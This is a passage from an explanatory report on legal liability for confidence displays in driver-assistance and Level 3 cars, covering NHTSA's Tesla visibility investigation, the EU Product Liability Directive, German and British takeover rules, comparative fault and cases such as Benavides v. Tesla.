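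NHTSA asked Tesla to list every alert that drivers see in poor visibility and to give the "decision threshold on the confidence value that triggers the alert". If Tesla's software has such a value, the answer would show how low the system's confidence must fall before it alerts the driver. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility, how much later the alert appears, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For each crash, it requested recreations of what the car's screen showed immediately before and during the incident. Investigators could use this material to compare what the driver saw with what the software had detected.

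Another request concerns a 2024 update that, according to NHTSA, changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its audible chime. A driver who is looking away from the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have had a good reason, for example if the alert appeared so often that drivers had begun to ignore it. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons, the measurements behind the decision and any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It has not concluded that the change caused a crash.

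The regulator also asked how many true and false alarms the visibility software produced, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms. In a lawsuit, the answers could show whether the company chose to miss more real problems in order to interrupt drivers less often. That choice can be reasonable, but a company that never measured its effect would struggle to defend it.

NHTSA listed 15 public claims about FSD and asked whether each was accurate. Tesla posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who has read such claims may take the absence of an alert in fog as confirmation that the car can cope, and the manufacturer would find it harder to argue that this reliance was unreasonable.

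Tesla had until 12 August to answer and faced penalties of up to $27,874 per day for each violation if it did not respond fully. News reports up to 5 December 2026 mention no published reply, recall or closure of the investigation. A recall would require Tesla to remedy the cars, but it would not decide whether the company owes anything to the people in a particular crash. Those people would still have to prove their claims in court, perhaps using documents the investigation had made public.

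### The European Union's new rules

In the European Union, the driver could rely on the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. As under the 1985 directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

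The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it comes installed in a car or arrives later as an update. The driver could therefore sue the carmaker and, in some cases, the company that supplied the display software. The directive's recitals (its introductory notes) exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A manufacturer might rely on this exclusion to defend a confidence reading, but would probably fail because the claim would be about the car and the software that produced the reading.

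A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. A confidence display is part of the car's presentation, so a high reading in fog could raise the level of safety that the public is entitled to expect in fog. An instruction to keep watching the road would count in the manufacturer's favour. However, according to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

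The manufacturer also remains responsible for software under its control after the sale. If an update in 2028 makes the display show too much confidence in fog, the company cannot escape liability by proving that the car was safe when it left the factory. In countries that keep the defence, it may still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to argue about fog, since published tests already show that detectors and their confidence scores can deteriorate in bad weather.

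#### Evidence and presumptions

The manufacturer holds most of the evidence, which is the driver's greatest practical problem. Under the directive, someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. In the fog case, this could include the car's log, the rule for calculating the 90%, and test results from similar weather. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

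A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. A display that froze at 90% for an hour might count as an obvious malfunction, but a confidence figure that was 30 points too high probably would not, because nobody could recognise the error without studying the data.

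The directive has another presumption for such cases. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the driver to prove the defect or its connection to the crash, even after disclosure, the driver need only show that it is likely. This could be important when a neural network produces confidence scores that even experts find hard to interpret. The manufacturer can rebut the presumptions, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes, so it can still win by showing that its 90% readings in fog were right 90% of the time. The driver could then argue that a car with that failure rate was itself defective.

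#### Which countries have adopted the rules

Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into national law. By August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, according to an updated overview by the law firm Covington (2025). Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had published bills. Some of these bills may have passed since then.

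The directive is meant to produce the same rules across the EU, but Covington found that national versions were beginning to diverge where countries have some discretion. Businesses are most concerned about the presumptions of defect and causation. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that an organisation representing businesses has asked the European Commission to explain how courts should interpret them.

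For several years, the outcome of a crash like the one in the fog could depend on when the carmaker put the car on the market. If that was in November 2026, the older rules would normally apply, even to a crash in 2030. The new rules would apply to an identical car first sold a few months later.

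## How the display changes the driver's share of the fault

A manufacturer that loses a lawsuit over a confidence display may have to pay only part of the damages. Under comparative fault, a court or jury assigns each party, including the driver, a percentage of the responsibility for the crash. The driver's share can be larger if the display dropped to low before the crash, since the driver then had notice of trouble, and smaller if it stayed at high, since the driver then has an excuse for not acting.

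### How courts divide the fault

Suppose the driver's injuries cost $1 million and a jury puts 45% of the fault on the driver and 55% on the manufacturer. The driver recovers $550,000. If the jury instead puts 55% on the driver, the driver recovers $450,000 in US states that only reduce the award, but nothing in the larger group of states that reject a claim once the injured person bears about half of the fault or more. In those states, the driver could lose the whole claim if a log showing that the bar read low for 20 seconds persuaded the jury to add ten points to the driver's share.

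The person in the truck did nothing wrong, so their compensation is not reduced for fault. How the jury divides the fault still matters to them, because in many states each defendant pays only its own share. If the jury puts most of the fault on a driver with little money or insurance, the injured person may never collect most of the award.

### What the driver must do at Level 2

At Level 2, the driver must supervise the car constantly, and the law treats them as the driver throughout. *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case from Japan in which a Tesla on Autopilot accelerated into the scene of an earlier expressway collision in 2018, killing one motorcyclist and injuring two others. A criminal court convicted the Tesla's driver of negligent driving. It did not decide whether Autopilot was defective,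 because nobody had established whether the car failed to detect the obstacle because of a malfunction or a known limitation.

### The German rule for Level 3

At Level 3, the driver may look away, so the law has to define when they must start driving again. Germany does this in its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. While the system drives, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over at any time. They must take over without delay in two situations:

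1. The system asks them to.
2. They recognise, or obvious circumstances should make them recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

According to a document from the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which a court must judge case by case.

The act also requires the car to be able to recognise when the driver needs to take control, and to signal this with enough time to spare. It does not define "enough" in seconds. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, had similarly objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft law did not define a timely request.

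These rules are in force. The German government's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026) proposed only one change to both sections, replacing the term "highly or fully automated" with "automated". The Deutscher Bundestag (2026) passed the bill on 26 March. The ministry's text, which includes amendments up to 12 May 2026, has the new term and the same duties.

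German law also presumes that the driver was at fault when the car injures someone else. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), the driver can avoid liability by proving that they took proper care. The car's registered keeper is liable even without fault, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. Someone hurt in the truck could therefore receive compensation without proving anything about the display. The display's reading would matter more to the driver's defence and to any later dispute between the insurer and the manufacturer.

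### The British rule for Level 3

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a sharper dividing line. It applies to cars that the government has authorised to drive without anyone monitoring them, which excludes Level 2. While such a system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" and, under section 47, commits no offence arising from the way the car drives.

The immunity ends after a "transition demand", the British term for a takeover request. The car must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, keep driving safely and legally during that period, and then signal that the time is up. A user who has still not taken over can be guilty of driving offences from that point, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with their inaction.

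In a criminal trial, the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. If one had run out but the user blames the car's response, they only need to present enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt.

No driver can rely on this immunity yet. The official text, which covers changes up to 12 June 2026, shows no commencement date for the sections on transition demands and immunity. The immunity covers only criminal offences, so it would not determine who must compensate an injured person.

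### Low and high readings without a takeover request

The four cases below cover a Level 2 and a Level 3 car in the fog, each with its display showing low or high confidence just before the crash. The car makes no takeover request in any of them. The duties in the middle column are settled, but the entries in the last column are inferences.

| Reading | The driver's duty | Likely effect on the driver's share |
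|---|---|---|
| Level 2, low | Supervise constantly | Rises, because the driver had notice |
| Level 2, high | Supervise constantly | May fall, but probably not to zero |
| Level 3, low | In Germany, take over if the trouble is obvious | Rises if the driver saw the reading or should have seen it |
| Level 3, high | In Germany, take over if the trouble is obvious | Falls, unless something else made the trouble obvious |

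Low displayed confidence in a Level 2 car is the worst case for the driver, because they already had to watch the road and the display gave them a specific reason to do so. Their best argument is that the confidence bar had dropped many times on clear roads without any trouble, which may make ignoring it understandable. But a Level 2 driver loses very little by responding to a false warning, since they should be watching the road anyway.

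When a Level 2 system displays high confidence, the driver is still responsible for supervising the car. But the display can explain why a reasonably careful person might have been slower to brake, and a jury could shift some of the fault to the manufacturer for that reason. This excuse is weaker if the driver was asleep or looking at a phone, because neither is allowed at any confidence level.

At Level 3, a low confidence reading can count against both the driver and the manufacturer. In Germany, the manufacturer could argue that the display made the trouble obvious. The driver could reply that the law allowed them to look away from the road, and that a silent bar is not obvious to someone watching a film. They could also argue that the car must signal when a human needs to take control, and ask why it only lowered a bar if its software had calculated that it was having difficulty. Under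 the British act, the user would keep their immunity, because a low bar does not demand that anyone take control within a set time.

Another section of the British act, not yet in force, makes it an offence to use the car if a careful and competent user would have found it obvious, when switching the system on, that the car's condition made this dangerous. A low confidence reading could be evidence of that if a broken camera caused it, but probably not if fog did, because the offence concerns the car's condition and not the weather.

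The driver's case is strongest when a Level 3 system shows high confidence and does not ask them to take over, because the law allows them to look away and the display gives no sign of trouble. In Germany, the high reading would help them rebut the presumption of fault. It would not help a driver who had looked up and seen the car drifting out of its lane, because the problem would have been obvious whatever the display showed.

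### A Level 3 car that shows medium confidence

The hardest case is a Level 3 car whose confidence bar falls from high to medium a minute before the crash, again with no takeover request. The manufacturer would argue that the drop was a warning to be careful, and the driver would argue that it came with no instruction to act.

Once the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is in force, a driver in a British criminal court would probably win the argument that a medium confidence reading is not a transition demand. A transition demand has to tell the user to take control by the end of a set period, and a medium reading gives no instruction or deadline.

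The German rule is less clear because its second trigger requires the driver to take over when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. Whether medium confidence makes this obvious depends partly on how the manufacturer describes those conditions. If the manual allows use only while the display reads high, the driver must take over when it drops to medium, but if the manual describes medium as normal in light rain, the same drop means very little. A manufacturer could therefore increase the driver's duties by changing a sentence in the manual, though a court might doubt that the drop is an obvious sign if few drivers have read that sentence.

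The driver's share of the fault also depends on what they noticed before the crash. A driver who was watching a film and never noticed a silent change in the instrument panel has a good defence, since the law allowed them to look away. If they noticed the change, looked up, saw a clear road and returned to the film, they behaved much as the display's designers presumably intended. If they saw thick fog and returned to the film anyway, the fog may have been the obvious circumstance, and the medium reading helps prove that they noticed the fog.

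How often the display shows medium confidence affects how much notice it gives. Suppose the system fails once in every 10,000 minutes of driving, and the display reads medium for 20% of all driving time and before 60% of failures. The chance of a failure in any given minute of medium confidence is

0.6 × 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0003

This is three times the average risk, so the reading is informative. But the system still fails only about once in 3,300 minutes of medium confidence, so a driver who took over whenever the bar read medium would drive for roughly 55 hours to prevent one failure, and would lose a fifth of the automated driving they had paid for. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer that blames a driver for ignoring a medium reading should have to produce the real figures.

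A medium reading without further explanation is probably best understood as, at most, a reason for a driver who notices it to look at the road, not as an instruction to take over. What the driver sees there determines what they must do. A designer could remove much of the doubt by adding a tone and the words "watch the road", and a driver who ignored that message would be much easier to blame.

### Benavides v. Tesla

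In Benavides v. Tesla, a jury divided the fault between an inattentive Level 2 driver and the manufacturer, though the case did not involve a confidence display. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

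In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The jury valued the harm at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Of that, $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

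Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

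The Chamber and three other business groups set out the case for Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups argue that none of these features was standard in 2019. They also point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that nobody needs a warning about the danger of driving without looking.

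A manufacturer would find it harder to argue that the danger was obvious if its own display had shown high confidence just before the crash, but a low reading would support that argument. A low reading might not have helped McGee, who was looking for his phone and could have missed a silent signal. Marquette University Law School reports that he had also triggered Autopilot's inattention warnings before.

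The driver's share could also affect the punitive damages. According to the brief, Florida law limits them to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million in compensation, which would allow up to $387 million. The business groups want it calculated from Tesla's 33% share, which would allow only about $128 million. If they are right, a display that moves fault onto the driver also lowers the limit. If Tesla's share were 20%, the limit would fall to about $77 million.

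The verdict is evidence that a jury can put most of the fault on a very careless driver and still hold the manufacturer liable to the people the car hit. The manufacturer's 33% share can't be applied to other crashes, because jurors chose it for these facts and the appeal could still overturn their decision. The verdict is also a poor guide to what injured drivers can expect. Marquette Law School notes that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and that under the rules in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would have recovered nothing.

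### The Japanese mock trial

Kitazaki and colleagues held a mock civil trial at Meiji University on 20 December 2022 in which the injured person was the driver. They held it for a committee of Japan's Society of Automotive Engineers to find out how a court would divide liability if everyone knew about the limits of human attention.

In the hypothetical crash, a driver had used a Level 2 system for about two hours and was feeling sleepy. The car was following a truck at 80 km/h, with its speed set to 120 km/h. When the truck suddenly changed lanes, an object appeared on the road ahead, and the car accelerated towards it. The driver braked and swerved, and the car left the road and overturned. He broke several bones, and a vase worth $130,000 was destroyed.

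He sued the manufacturer and the dealer for $268,000. A human-factors expert testified that people miss more after about 30 minutes of monitoring, and that a driver who has seen a system detect cars reliably may expect it to detect everything. The startling acceleration could also have made him steer too sharply.

The court found no design defect. The car met the safety standards, and the judgment described driver monitoring systems as a future measure still under discussion. However, the court found that the manufacturer's warnings and instructions were defective and that the dealer had failed to explain the system. It held that handing over a manual was not enough. The driver had signed a written explanation at the dealership, but nobody had talked him through it or told him that the car might accelerate towards an object.

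The court put 60% of the fault on the driver because he could easily have seen and avoided the object if he had been watching the road properly. It put the other 40% on the two defendants together, so he received $107,000. The court accepted that his attention may have declined naturally, but held that this did not reduce his duty.

The crash was fictional, so the judgment is not binding, and a real court with different evidence might have divided the fault differently. The imaginary car also had no confidence display. Still, the court's reasoning suggests that a manufacturer could not use a confidence display in place of an explanation of the system's limits. The court wanted drivers to learn in advance about typical situations that the system cannot handle, and they would not learn from a drop in displayed confidence from high to medium that the car ignores objects on the road. If the display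 had shown high confidence while the car accelerated towards the object, the driver's case would probably have been stronger, since he already believed that the system would avoid it.

### Blaming a driver who cannot act in time

The mock court's view of attention illustrates a common objection to shared driving. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

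A confidence display could make this worse by creating a record that the driver had notice. Suppose the car is approaching the stopped truck at 110 km/h and the bar drops to low two seconds before it would reach the truck. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared still hits the truck at about 81 km/h, but the log would record that the display had warned them.

The shortest warning that lets a driver stop in time is the stopping distance divided by the speed:

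*T* = *t* + *v* / (2*a*)

As before, *t* is the reaction time, *v* the speed and *a* the braking rate. For a driver who is watching the road and reacts in one second, the minimum warning time is 3.2 seconds. If a Level 3 driver needs six seconds to put down a tablet, understand the scene and start braking, it is 8.2 seconds. A later warning can still reduce the force of the crash, but a court should not treat it as a chance to prevent the crash.

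William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have proposed liability rules to deal with this problem, though the rules are not current law. In broad terms, they would treat the driving software as a driver with its own duty of care and make the manufacturer responsible when the software drives negligently. A human who shares the driving could be blamed only after having a fair opportunity to take over. Under such rules, a drop in confidence two seconds before a crash would probably not shift any fault to the driver.

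The main reply to Elish's objection is that a timely warning gives the driver a real chance to act. With a minute's notice, the driver in the fog could slow down enough to stop for the truck. The heartbeat experiment gives this reply some support, since drivers with that display took over more safely. A Level 2 driver without a display has the same legal duty to supervise but less help meeting it, so withholding the reading would not spare them the blame.

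This reply is convincing for a warning that comes early and is usually right. It is weaker for a display that often reads low for no reason, particularly at Level 3, where responding to every drop would take away the freedom the driver had paid for. To tell these cases apart, a court needs to know when the reading changed and how often it had changed before. German law requires Level 3 cars to record when the system was driving and when it made a takeover request, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste do not mention confidence readings among the data. The driver may therefore have to ask the manufacturer for the readings a court needs to determine their share of the fault.

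## Why manufacturers might withhold confidence, and what silence risks

A manufacturer that leaves out a confidence display avoids most arguments about what the display showed, and drivers cannot claim that a high reading misled them. But the software may still calculate a confidence level. If that level was low shortly before a crash, an injured person can ask why nobody told the driver.

### Reasons to show nothing

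Each confidence reading is a statement that someone may later prove wrong. If 100,000 cars each use the system for an hour a day, and the display updates once a second, drivers will be shown 360 million readings a day. Even an error rate of one in a million would make 360 of those badly wrong. A company's lawyers can check a manual before it is printed, but they cannot check each reading before the driver sees it.

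Confidence readings also become evidence once the car stores them. Jurors may struggle with a file of detection scores, but they will easily understand a record showing that the confidence bar read "high" until the car hit a truck. Stored readings help the manufacturer if the bar dropped a minute before the crash, so a company with a good display has less to fear from them.

Low readings might also reduce sales, especially because carmakers have no common scale. Suppose two companies use identical software, but one shows "medium" when confidence falls below 0.8 and the other when it falls below 0.6. The first company's cars would show "medium" more often, and a reviewer could easily conclude that they drive worse.

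Evidence on how customers would react is mixed. *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated an automated car's ability to recognise pedestrians lower when they were shown several of the car's functions at once than when they saw no such information. In the pedestrian study *Uncertainty on Display*, 12 participants expected to trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, while eight reported less trust. One participant thought communicating uncertainty suggested honesty, but said a figure such as 20% made them question the car's actions.

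Drivers may also misread a confidence display or simply dislike it. Researchers have tested this reason more directly than the others.

### What manufacturers have said

No carmaker appears to have publicly given any of these reasons for leaving out a confidence display. Their published concerns are about Level 3 itself. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (2026), some executives and industry experts argue that passing control back and forth between car and driver is unworkable or unsafe and raises difficult questions of liability. Paul Thomas, who runs the North American business of the supplier Bosch, doubted that Level 3 would ever make financial sense.

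General Motors has come closer to stating the commercial reason. In *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM*, Harber (2026) quotes John Kaychi, who leads the product team for the company's eyes-off system. Kaychi argues that if customers don't trust the technology "it won't stick", and that the company must "protect the brand". He does not mention confidence displays, and his argument could support either hiding low readings to protect customers' trust or showing them to earn it.

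The more explicit claims about manufacturers' motives come from researchers, not from companies explaining their own decisions. Jansen and colleagues call manufacturers "unlikely to communicate" the weaknesses of their software, but they cite no company's statement. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of research, predicts that, because of liability, the industry will not introduce a system that distracts drivers unless the car can bring itself to a safe state when they do not respond. Both claims are plausible readings of the industry's interests.

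Some people in the industry have favoured clearer communication. At a legal conference in 2018, David Cades of the engineering firm Exponent stressed the choice of terms for automated features because people might misunderstand the technology, according to FenderBender's *AVs Creating Major Legal Concerns for OEMs*. In *Increasing Trust in Automated Driving*, the supplier Aptiv advises carmakers to tell people "honestly and accurately" where the technology stands. That advice is about what companies tell the public about their progress, so a company could follow it without showing drivers any live confidence readings.

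GM has also applied for a US patent on a confidence display. The application, *Displaying Automated Driving System Status for Vehicle Occupant Awareness*, was published on 5 December 2024 and is owned by GM Global Technology Operations LLC. It describes a controller that determines an "automation confidence level" for a particular location around the car and uses the result to notify the occupant. Such a display could, for example, show low confidence for the junction ahead instead of a single bar for the whole drive.

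The same GM company owns the patent *Display systems and methods for autonomous vehicles* (Degani, Green and colleagues, 2016), which covers a display of the system's confidence in the car's driving plan. Neither document commits GM to selling such a display or proves that one would work well, but they make it hard for GM to argue that it never considered the idea.

### Whether drivers misread or dislike a confidence symbol

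*Does a Confidence Level for Automated Driving Time Estimations Improve the Subjective Evaluation ...* (Hecht, Danner and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that drivers may not want a confidence symbol. The study's simulated Level 3 car counted down the minutes until the driver would have to take over. The symbol showed the system's confidence in that estimate, not in its ability to handle the road.

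In a pilot study, five people saw four designs for showing confidence, each next to a countdown reading 20 minutes, with no explanation of what the symbol meant. Four of the five thought a vertical coloured bar showed the remaining time, and most made the same mistake with a ring-shaped bar. They ranked a smiley face last and found a percentage in steps of five unrealistically precise. A medium confidence level was hard to interpret in every design.

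Much of the confusion about time probably arose because the bar was next to a countdown and looked like part of it. People might not make that mistake if the bar were elsewhere on the dashboard. The difficulty with medium readings is more worrying for confidence displays in general, because a driver in fog would also have to work out what a medium reading means.

For the main experiment, the researchers switched to a symbol like a phone's signal-strength icon, removed the colours and added a label. Thirty-two people took two drives of about 20 minutes, one with the symbol and one without, while using a phone or tablet. In three of the four automated stretches on each drive, the countdown jumped by two or three minutes.

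Twenty-one participants preferred the version without the symbol and 11 preferred the one with it. Six felt that the symbol helped them plan their activities, 18 did not, and eight were undecided. However, it had no significant effect on trust, acceptance, usability or frustration.

The symbol was meant to prepare people for jumps in the countdown, but only three of the 16 people who noticed the jumps preferred the version with the symbol, compared with eight of the other 16. One explanation is that the symbol warned people that the time might change, but not when or in which direction.

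These results only weakly support hiding the system's confidence in its driving. Participants lost a few minutes of a game or video when the countdown was wrong, whereas a driver in fog might avoid a crash by looking up. The symbol also showed 100% for 13 of the 17 minutes of automated driving, so it seldom gave drivers useful information. Drivers have responded better to other displays. Hecht and colleagues note that Beller's human-like symbol increased acceptance, and in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, drivers with the uncertainty bars found the system about as usable as those without them.

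### Drivers also misread the displays they already have

Manufacturers cannot prevent misunderstanding by showing only status icons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested how well people understood the instrument panel of a 2017 Mercedes E-Class. The car's Level 2 system was called Drive Pilot, a name Mercedes later gave to its Level 3 system.

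IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a study in which 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position and answered questions about whether the automatic speed control and lane centring were working and, if not, why. Half had received a short introduction to the icons. Nearly everyone could tell when the car had detected a vehicle ahead, but most could not work out what was happening when the vehicle ahead was still too far away to be detected. The introduction did not help.

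In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface usability*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers either a simple or a complex display panel. They report that the panel's complexity made no difference to whether people recognised that the system had not detected a vehicle. Training helped people notice when lane centring was inactive, but many still could not explain why.

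The volunteers watched videos instead of driving, so the study measures understanding rather than safety. Still, it shows a weakness of status displays that rely on drivers to notice a missing icon. A falling confidence bar would be easier to notice. But if the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead and the bar stayed high, the driver would be no better informed than the volunteers were.

Later work suggests that a better interface may not be enough. Novakazi describes an experiment in which 16 people rode on a public highway in a car that simulated Level 2 and Level 3 driving. They made mistakes with both interfaces tested, including confusion about which mode the car was in. Their preconceptions about the system were a major cause. The Department for Transport review likewise found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and of where Level 2 systems work.

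A system's name can create such preconceptions. IIHS also surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names. Forty-eight per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. A driver who sees no confidence reading will still form an opinion of the system, perhaps from its name or from half an hour of smooth driving.

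### The case against silence

Suppose the car in the fog has no confidence display. Thirty seconds before it reaches the stopped truck, its software calculates 40% confidence, but the driver sees only an icon showing that the system is on. They cannot sue over a misleading reading, and Judge Chhabria's order in the Mendoza case suggests that a claim of concealment would first require a duty to disclose. Their better claims are failure to warn and design defect. The argument has four premises:

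1. The car calculated low confidence.
2. The manufacturer could have told the driver.
3. A useful warning was feasible.
4. The driver would have acted on it in time.

The car's log may prove the first premise, but the manufacturer can dispute what the 40% means. It might be the score for one distant road sign, not an estimate of how well the car can handle the fog. And if the detector missed the truck completely, there may have been no low confidence score to disclose, so the argument does not apply to some of the most dangerous failures.

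On the second premise, the manufacturer could have told the driver through the car's screen or loudspeaker. It would reply that the software calculates thousands of values, most of which would mean nothing to a driver. This is a good reply if the software never used the 40% for anything important. It is much weaker if the car slowed down because of the 40%, since the engineers then trusted the value enough to control the car with it but did not tell the driver.

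The third premise requires a warning that helps more than it annoys. A message such as "poor visibility, watch the road" might have been enough, so the driver does not have to argue for a graded bar. Tesla's visibility alerts, the subject of NHTSA's investigation EA26002, show that such messages are technically possible. A simulator study co-authored by Heiko Wersing of the Honda Research Institute Europe also gives some support for sharing imperfect information. In the study, a vibrating device signalled nearby events and how uncertain the system was about them. People performed better with the uncertain information than with a more conservative version.

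The manufacturer's best answer is that false warnings would far outnumber correct ones on easy roads, but it would need data from its own cars to show this. Hecht's results would help the manufacturer argue that drivers do not want a confidence symbol, but not that they would ignore a clear warning about fog.

On the last premise, 30 seconds would have been enough. At 110 km/h the car was more than 900 metres from the truck, so the driver could have slowed down long before the truck came into view. The manufacturer could argue that the driver would not have acted on a warning, citing the Volvo drivers who watched the road and still did not brake. Some US states make this defence harder by presuming that the person would have followed an adequate warning unless the manufacturer provides evidence otherwise.

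### Logs as evidence of what the manufacturer knew

A log from one crash can show that the software calculated 40% confidence, but not that anyone at the company knew what 40% meant for safety. Records from many cars can be evidence that the company knew. Harber reports that the cars GM has already sold can provide "massive real-world fleet telemetry", or data sent back from the road. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers compare the confidence values in such data with what happened next, and find that failures are 20 times as common when confidence is below 50%. The company then knows that low values are dangerous, even if no driver has ever seen one.

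A confidence value that isn't shown on the dashboard can still become evidence in court. In a US lawsuit, the injured person can demand relevant logs, test reports and e-mails before trial, and the new EU rules on evidence also allow courts to order disclosure. *Passing the Driving Baton*, an article by the US law firm Warner Norcross + Judd, notes that advanced data recorders can store more detail and withstand damage better.

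A company could choose not to record confidence, but it would lose evidence that might clear it when the system was working well and the driver caused the crash. It is much riskier to delete records once a lawsuit is likely, because a US judge can punish deliberate destruction by telling the jury to assume the missing data would have hurt the company.

Regulators may also take the choice away from manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*, part of a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a British proposal from September 2024 to include Level 2 data in the UN's work on data storage for automated driving. The list does not show whether the proposal succeeded or whether it would cover confidence values.

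### When a value is too unreliable to justify a warning

A company has no reason to pass on a value that does not predict trouble. One way to judge this is to compare how often the value is low before a failure with how often it is low otherwise:

*L* = P(low | failure) / P(low | no failure)

If *L* is 1, a low confidence value provides no information about whether the system is about to fail. For example, the scores from the lidar detector that Yatbaz's group tested were slightly worse than chance at identifying moments when it had missed a road user. Displaying those scores could have misled drivers, and the manufacturer would have a strong defence for withholding them.

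A low confidence value can be informative even if it is usually a false alarm. Suppose *L* is 20 and the system fails in one of every 10,000 minutes. A low value then raises the chance of a failure in that minute to about 1 in 500. That is far too low to justify demanding that a Level 3 driver take over, but it might justify reminding a Level 2 driver to watch the road.

Even if no single confidence reading is reliable enough to show drivers, the readings together may reveal a pattern. If confidence and performance both fall in thick fog across thousands of drives, the manufacturer has reason to warn drivers about fog or prevent them from using the system in it. Unreliable individual readings would explain why the company did not show a graded confidence bar, but not why it let the system keep driving in fog without warning drivers.

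A manufacturer also takes a legal risk if it never tests whether low confidence values predict failures. Failure-to-warn claims cover dangers that a manufacturer should have known about, and without testing, it would have little evidence that low values don't predict failures.

### What the rules require manufacturers to tell drivers

The main international rules for Level 2 are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which entered into force on 22 September 2024. The European Union and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations, but the United States does not. Under the original version, the car must tell the driver:

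- whether the system is active or on standby
- what manoeuvre it is carrying out or intends to carry out
- when the driver needs to do something
- when it has detected that it has reached one of its limits, or is approaching one
- when it has detected a failure.

The regulation calls these limits "system boundaries", and the manufacturer defines them. When the car detects that it is approaching one, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time". If the car cannot detect a particular limit, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe.

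None of these provisions requires a graded confidence value. A car that is still within its limits does not have to tell the driver that its confidence has fallen to 55%. But if the manufacturer defines confidence below 50% as a limit, the car must notify the driver when confidence falls that low. That gives manufacturers some incentive to define limits in other terms, such as speed or road type, although the authority also assesses those definitions.

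A manufacturer could probably add a graded display under these rules, but the display's messages would have to be timely and unambiguous and must not confuse the driver. The regulation also requires strategies to avoid over-reliance. The instrument panel is an awkward place for a confidence bar under the regulation, because the car must treat a driver looking there as looking away from the driving task and, after five seconds at most, ask them to look back at the road.

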